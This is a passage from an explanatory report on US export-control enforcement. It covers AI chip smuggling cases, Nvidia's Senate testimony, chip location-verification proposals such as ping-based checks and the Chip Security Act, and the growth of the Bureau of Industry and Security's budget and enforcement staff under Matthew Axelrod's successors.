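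In another case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which they say entered China.

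EconoTimes reviewed five of the American prosecutions, including Super Micro's, and counted 14 defendants. Some have pleaded guilty, but in one case a court excluded key evidence. So even after detecting a scheme, agents may spend years on a case that fails.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported. He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its products move through the supply chain. The Super Micro indictment does not contradict him on that point, since prosecutors have not charged Nvidia and describe a fraud against the server maker's own compliance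 staff.

Megaspeed is a harder case for Nvidia. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months after Huang had heard of the investigation. Senators also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers even before the hearing (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

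### What sellers can check

Axelrod appealed to industry on the grounds that companies know their own business better than the government does. This is plausible for AI chips, since a supplier knows roughly how much power and space a data centre needs and can ask why a little-known firm wants thousands of servers. It can also refuse a sale without proving a crime. BIS needs few extra agents for this because the seller pays for the work.

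The weakness is that the seller who runs the checks also profits from the order. If the allegations are true, a senior executive at Super Micro helped defeat his own company's checks. A stricter audit would help little unless the auditors were independent of the sales staff and could compare serial numbers with working machines. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to both Huang and the board. It will also require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

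### Location verification

American officials have secretly put location trackers in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but it becomes useless once someone finds it or throws away the packaging.

Location verification is meant to continue after chips are delivered. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to establish its own position. They judged whether each method was accurate and secure, and whether officials could verify its results and repeat it. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

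In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion could have caused the delay. If a chip does not reply at all, investigators have a reason to look for it but no information about where it is.

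The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about cost and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This result strongly favours ping-based checks, but it comes from a model, and nobody has yet run such a system on a national scale. Feldgoise said that the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

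A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or a customer with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, similarly called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the legislation, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Still, Nvidia's new tracking software makes the industry's objection less convincing.

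Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. The Chip Security Act does not require a mechanism that disables a chip, as its supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund point out in *The Chip Security Act*. But any channel through which a chip reports its location still needs protection from hackers, so some security concern remains.

Members of Congress introduced the Act in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December it was not yet law. As drafted, it would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, but companies might be able to comply through inspections or their own attestations instead of ping-based checks. An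 attestation would add little in a case like Super Micro's, where the alleged conspirators were already supplying false documents. Ping-based checks would produce better leads, but BIS would still need people to follow them up, which the CSET researchers recommend doing through physical inspections.

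## After government: Axelrod's comments and the growth of BIS, 2025 and 2026

Since leaving office in January 2025, Axelrod has commented on BIS mainly in press interviews. Many of these comments appeared in trade publications that charge for access, and are free to read only as a sentence or two quoted on the website of his firm, Gibson Dunn. These excerpts give his reactions to particular events but seldom his reasons, and the firm chose which ones to post.

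### The forecast of large fines

In February 2025, days before he joined Gibson Dunn, Axelrod told Reuters that large companies were likely to face heavy fines in the coming months. He said his office had hoped to finish some major investigations in 2024, but "it looks like it will now be 2025", according to Air Freight News' reprint of the story, *Big fines coming for companies with export violations*. He had supervised those investigations until the month before, and he was about to start advising companies that might be worried about such fines. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, made a similar promise in March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025).

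Axelrod would not say which companies he meant. Reuters named two that were under investigation: Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

Cadence settled in July 2025, admitting 61 violations and pleading guilty to exporting design tools without a licence. Its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS imposed a $95 million penalty, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), the congressional testimony of David Peters, who now holds Axelrod's old post. Forfeitures of $45 million brought the total to $140 million.

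In February 2026, BIS announced its $252 million settlement with Applied Materials. After BIS put a customer of Applied Materials on the Entity List, the company had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea and kept supplying the customer from there without a licence. Peters called the penalty the legal maximum and the second largest that BIS had ever imposed acting alone. Axelrod's forecast was right about Cadence, but a few weeks too early if he also meant Applied Materials.

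Both investigations began before BIS grew, so neither case shows what a larger staff can do. Cadence received its first subpoena from the Commerce Department in 2021, and Reuters reported the Applied Materials investigation in 2023. A third large penalty, about $36 million for the German manufacturer Bosch in June 2026, arose from the company's failure to deal with a rule that BIS introduced in 2020.

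Jeffrey Kessler, who has run BIS since March 2025, presented the fines as a change of direction. In his testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he said that total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But 2024 was an unusually low starting point, because BIS had imposed its record $300 million penalty on Seagate in 2023. A few big cases still dominate the totals. In the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, and Applied Materials accounted for about 98% of that.

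### Cost-cutting and trade policy in 2025

While Lutnick was promising more enforcement, the White House budget office froze $20 million of the bureau's money, about a tenth of its budget. Most of the bureau's senior leaders had taken forced "early retirement" in the first two months of the Trump administration, according to Export Compliance Manager's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025). Axelrod told the magazine that there was "tension" between the administration's wish for aggressive enforcement and its focus on cutting costs. He said of possible further staff cuts, "Fewer agents and analysts generally means fewer enforcement activities."

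The same month, Axelrod said BIS would be aggressive towards companies that broke its rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Says BIS Will Continue to Pursue Companies* (2025). Both statements can be true, because an agency that loses staff can finish old cases while opening fewer new ones. BIS imposed much larger penalties in 2025 than in 2024, despite the freeze.

In July, after the administration had lifted some export controls as part of a trade deal with China, Axelrod warned that China might later ask the US to lift older controls that matter more to national security, as reported in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Discusses U.S. Export Control Concessions with Dow Jones Risk Journal* (2025). In October he said that BIS's enforcement team was "going to be happy" with the new rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod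 and Lindsay Wardlaw Interviewed by Export Compliance Daily* (2025). BIS suspended the rule the next month in response to trade negotiations with China. This concession only partly fits his warning, since the rule was a few weeks old and he had been worried about long-standing controls.

In August 2025 Axelrod criticised a proposal to give export licences only to companies that shared their revenue with the government. He said it would create an "unavoidable conflict of interest" for BIS and damage public confidence that its decisions rested on national security, according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Discusses BIS Revenue-Sharing and Export License Challenges* (2025). In January 2026 the administration adopted a related arrangement, a 25% tariff on some of the AI chips it was willing to let China buy. The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers,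 as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains. A tariff set in advance leaves less room for bargaining with individual companies, but the government still earns more when BIS approves more sales.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The administration meanwhile asked Congress for the kind of expansion Axelrod had wanted. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, it requested $303 million for BIS, 59% more than the year before. Kessler told a House subcommittee that the money would pay for nearly 200 more agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, Axios reported. A House bill included a large increase, but the Senate committee proposed only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million.

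The request for fiscal year 2027 is much larger, at $450 million.

| Fiscal year | Requested for BIS | Approved by Congress | Enforcement staff requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $191 million | – |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million (up 23%) | Nearly 200 more agents; overseas officers from 12 to 30 |
| 2027 | $450 million | No full-year budget by early December 2026 | 290 more agents; overseas officers from 25 to 65 |

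The 40 extra overseas officers are probably included in the 290 agents. Kessler said Export Enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, an increase of 370. The request also covers 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), and 57 staff to generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. These and the 290 agents add up to 370, so another 40 officers would exceed the planned increase.

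Both chambers' spending committees support most of the 2027 request. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million. The Senate committee's draft of 12 November 2026, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414.2 million. Neither bill has become law. On 1 September Congress passed a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December, Smith (2026) reports in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Stopgap bills usually hold agencies at roughly the previous year's funding, so BIS cannot count on the larger budget when it hires.

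BIS nevertheless began recruiting after its 2026 funding increase, especially agents and overseas officers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). By June 2026 some of the new agents were working on cases, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026).

The number of agents now in post is less clear. Axelrod put it at about 150 in December 2024. Kessler's figure of 299 covers all positions in the enforcement unit, including analysts, and he did not say how many were vacant. He described 25 officials as "stationed overseas", but that number was the baseline for a budget request, so some of those posts may be vacant too.

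Lutnick has defended the cost with the same argument Axelrod used in office, that enforcement pays for itself. According to Sheppard Mullin, he told Congress that agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. Peters's figures for fiscal year 2025 support the lower end. Export Enforcement received $87 million and produced $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, or 3.2 times its funding, but Cadence alone accounts for about half of that. The new agents and their support staff would cost about $152 million a year, so they would have to bring in another $456 million in fines annually to reach even the lower end of Lutnick's range. That is one and a half times the Seagate penalty.

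### Whether more agents bring more cases

"The math is pretty simple," Axelrod said of the hiring in April 2026. "More agents means more investigations, which ultimately means more enforcement actions." Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026) gives no further explanation. He is probably right over several years, and "ultimately" allows for a delay.

The delay could be long. Gregory Dunlap, who ran the bureau's Los Angeles field office until May 2025 and then joined the law firm Akin, said that new agents could need months or longer to learn the regulations well enough to run an investigation. Most field offices had only 10 to 12 agents, each covering several states, he said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*. Many agents might be handling 30 cases at once, and a complicated case takes years. Cadence settled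 four years after its first subpoena, so if an agent hired in 2026 opened a similar case in 2027, the penalty might come in 2031.

Long investigations also risk missing the legal deadline. The government generally has five years to act on an export violation, and Peters has asked Congress to extend this to ten, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). More agents would help BIS meet the deadline even if it opened no additional cases. If 290 recruits joined Axelrod's 150 agents and shared the existing work equally, each agent's caseload would fall from 30 to about 10. BIS might reasonably use much of the increase to finish investigations sooner, in which case the number of cases would grow less than the number of agents.

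To prove a violation, agents must establish that the item needed a licence, and for that they usually have to ask the licensing side of BIS in Washington. Dunlap thought that having technical experts within Export Enforcement would speed this up. The 2027 request includes 38 engineers to make these assessments and testify in criminal cases, but it places them in the licensing unit. Like Axelrod, Dunlap also wanted more analysts and better computer systems. He was sceptical about requiring chips to report their location, because he expected many false alarms that BIS would have to investigate one by one.

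Staff turnover is harder to solve with a budget increase, because new agents learn partly from experienced colleagues and BIS lost many of its senior leaders in early 2025. Miller & Chevalier listed "significant personnel turnover", along with a long government shutdown, among the reasons BIS engaged less with the public and processed licences more slowly over the following year and a half. Recruitment itself may be easy, since Dunlap expected a job announcement to attract thousands of applicants.

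Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". His request would slightly more than double its size. BIS has also added to the unit's work. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November 2026 rule on AI chips brings much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres. Legal sales to China also need monitoring to check that buyers keep to the conditions of their licences.

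### Decisions that do not depend on staff

In September 2026 Axelrod criticised BIS over its use of the Entity List rather than its lack of resources. BIS had not added any company or address to the list since October 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Discusses Hong Kong Addresses in Iran Sanctions* (2026), he called the list an important and powerful tool and said, "I'm not sure why BIS seems to have paused its use". He was discussing Chinese companies accused of supporting Iran, and thought BIS could use the list alongside the Treasury's sanctions.

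Trade negotiations are a more likely reason for the pause than a shortage of staff. BIS added 143 parties to the list between March and October 2025, when its budget was smaller, and then stopped completely just as it was hiring. At a House hearing in July 2026, members of both parties took the freeze as a sign that enforcement had become less important than diplomacy with China, according to Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service. If they are right, new analysts could prepare evidence against hundreds of companies without BIS listing any of them.

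The same hearing covered guidance that BIS had issued on 31 May 2026 about sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. BIS presented the guidance as a reminder that its older licence requirement for such sales still applied, although it had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier. Critics were more concerned about chips that had already been delivered. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler whether the guidance let Chinese companies keep Nvidia Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or other loopholes. Those chips are more advanced than any the government allows Chinese companies to buy. Representative Young Kim, also a Republican, raised a separate possible loophole, that Chinese companies could obtain American-designed chips through chip manufacturers' overseas subsidiaries, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

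The government's account and Huizenga's reading are compatible, because a licence requirement for new sales does not by itself recover chips that a company already has. BIS would need many investigators to trace those chips, but it would first have to decide to pursue them, and that decision requires no funding.

The law also caps the size of a fine. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, so a more thorough investigation of the same sales could not have produced a larger administrative penalty. Peters has asked Congress to consider raising the maximum.

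BIS has also shown that it can do more with powers it already had. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had never brought a case on the basis that a company was aware of a high probability of a violation. In July 2025, before Congress had approved any of the new money, it fined Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a California chip company, $4.25 million over exports to Huawei. According to Dunlap, the order relied partly on that standard.

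### More penalties, less outreach

Penalties have risen while the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). In November, CSIS published *Mind the Gap*, in which Powers (2026) also described BIS as engaging less with industry and proposed ways to keep the burden on companies manageable. Dunlap, by contrast, predicted in 2025 that a larger budget would mean more visits to companies, including small ones that had never dealt with BIS.

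The 2027 request may not reverse the decline. The law firm Sheppard Mullin found nothing in it about the backlog of licence applications or better guidance for businesses. The firm also cited reports that BIS had told licensing officers not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Law firms earn money by explaining unclear government rules, but they also hear early from companies that cannot get an answer.

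Axelrod had treated outreach as part of enforcement. In April 2025 he said that BIS would "rather educate industry" so that companies complied from the start than punish them afterwards. This was his account of the bureau's view, but it matches what he told exporters when he was in office. Speaking later about the diversion of AI chips, he said that BIS saw this as "an all-hands-on-deck moment" and that freight companies and banks had to help as well as manufacturers, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and trade data.

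Some of the recent penalties support the case for prevention. BIS said that Bosch's small American export compliance team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the 2020 rule, and that this contributed directly to the violations. It found that compliance staff at Applied Materials had wrongly used a customs-law test for imports to decide whether equipment assembled in South Korea still counted as American. Clearer advice might have prevented the Bosch violations at far less cost than a long investigation. It is less certain that advice would have changed much at Applied Materials, a large company that moved the work to avoid losing a customer. Training would not have stopped the smugglers accused of relabelling chips or building fake servers, who allegedly knew the rules and set out to evade them.
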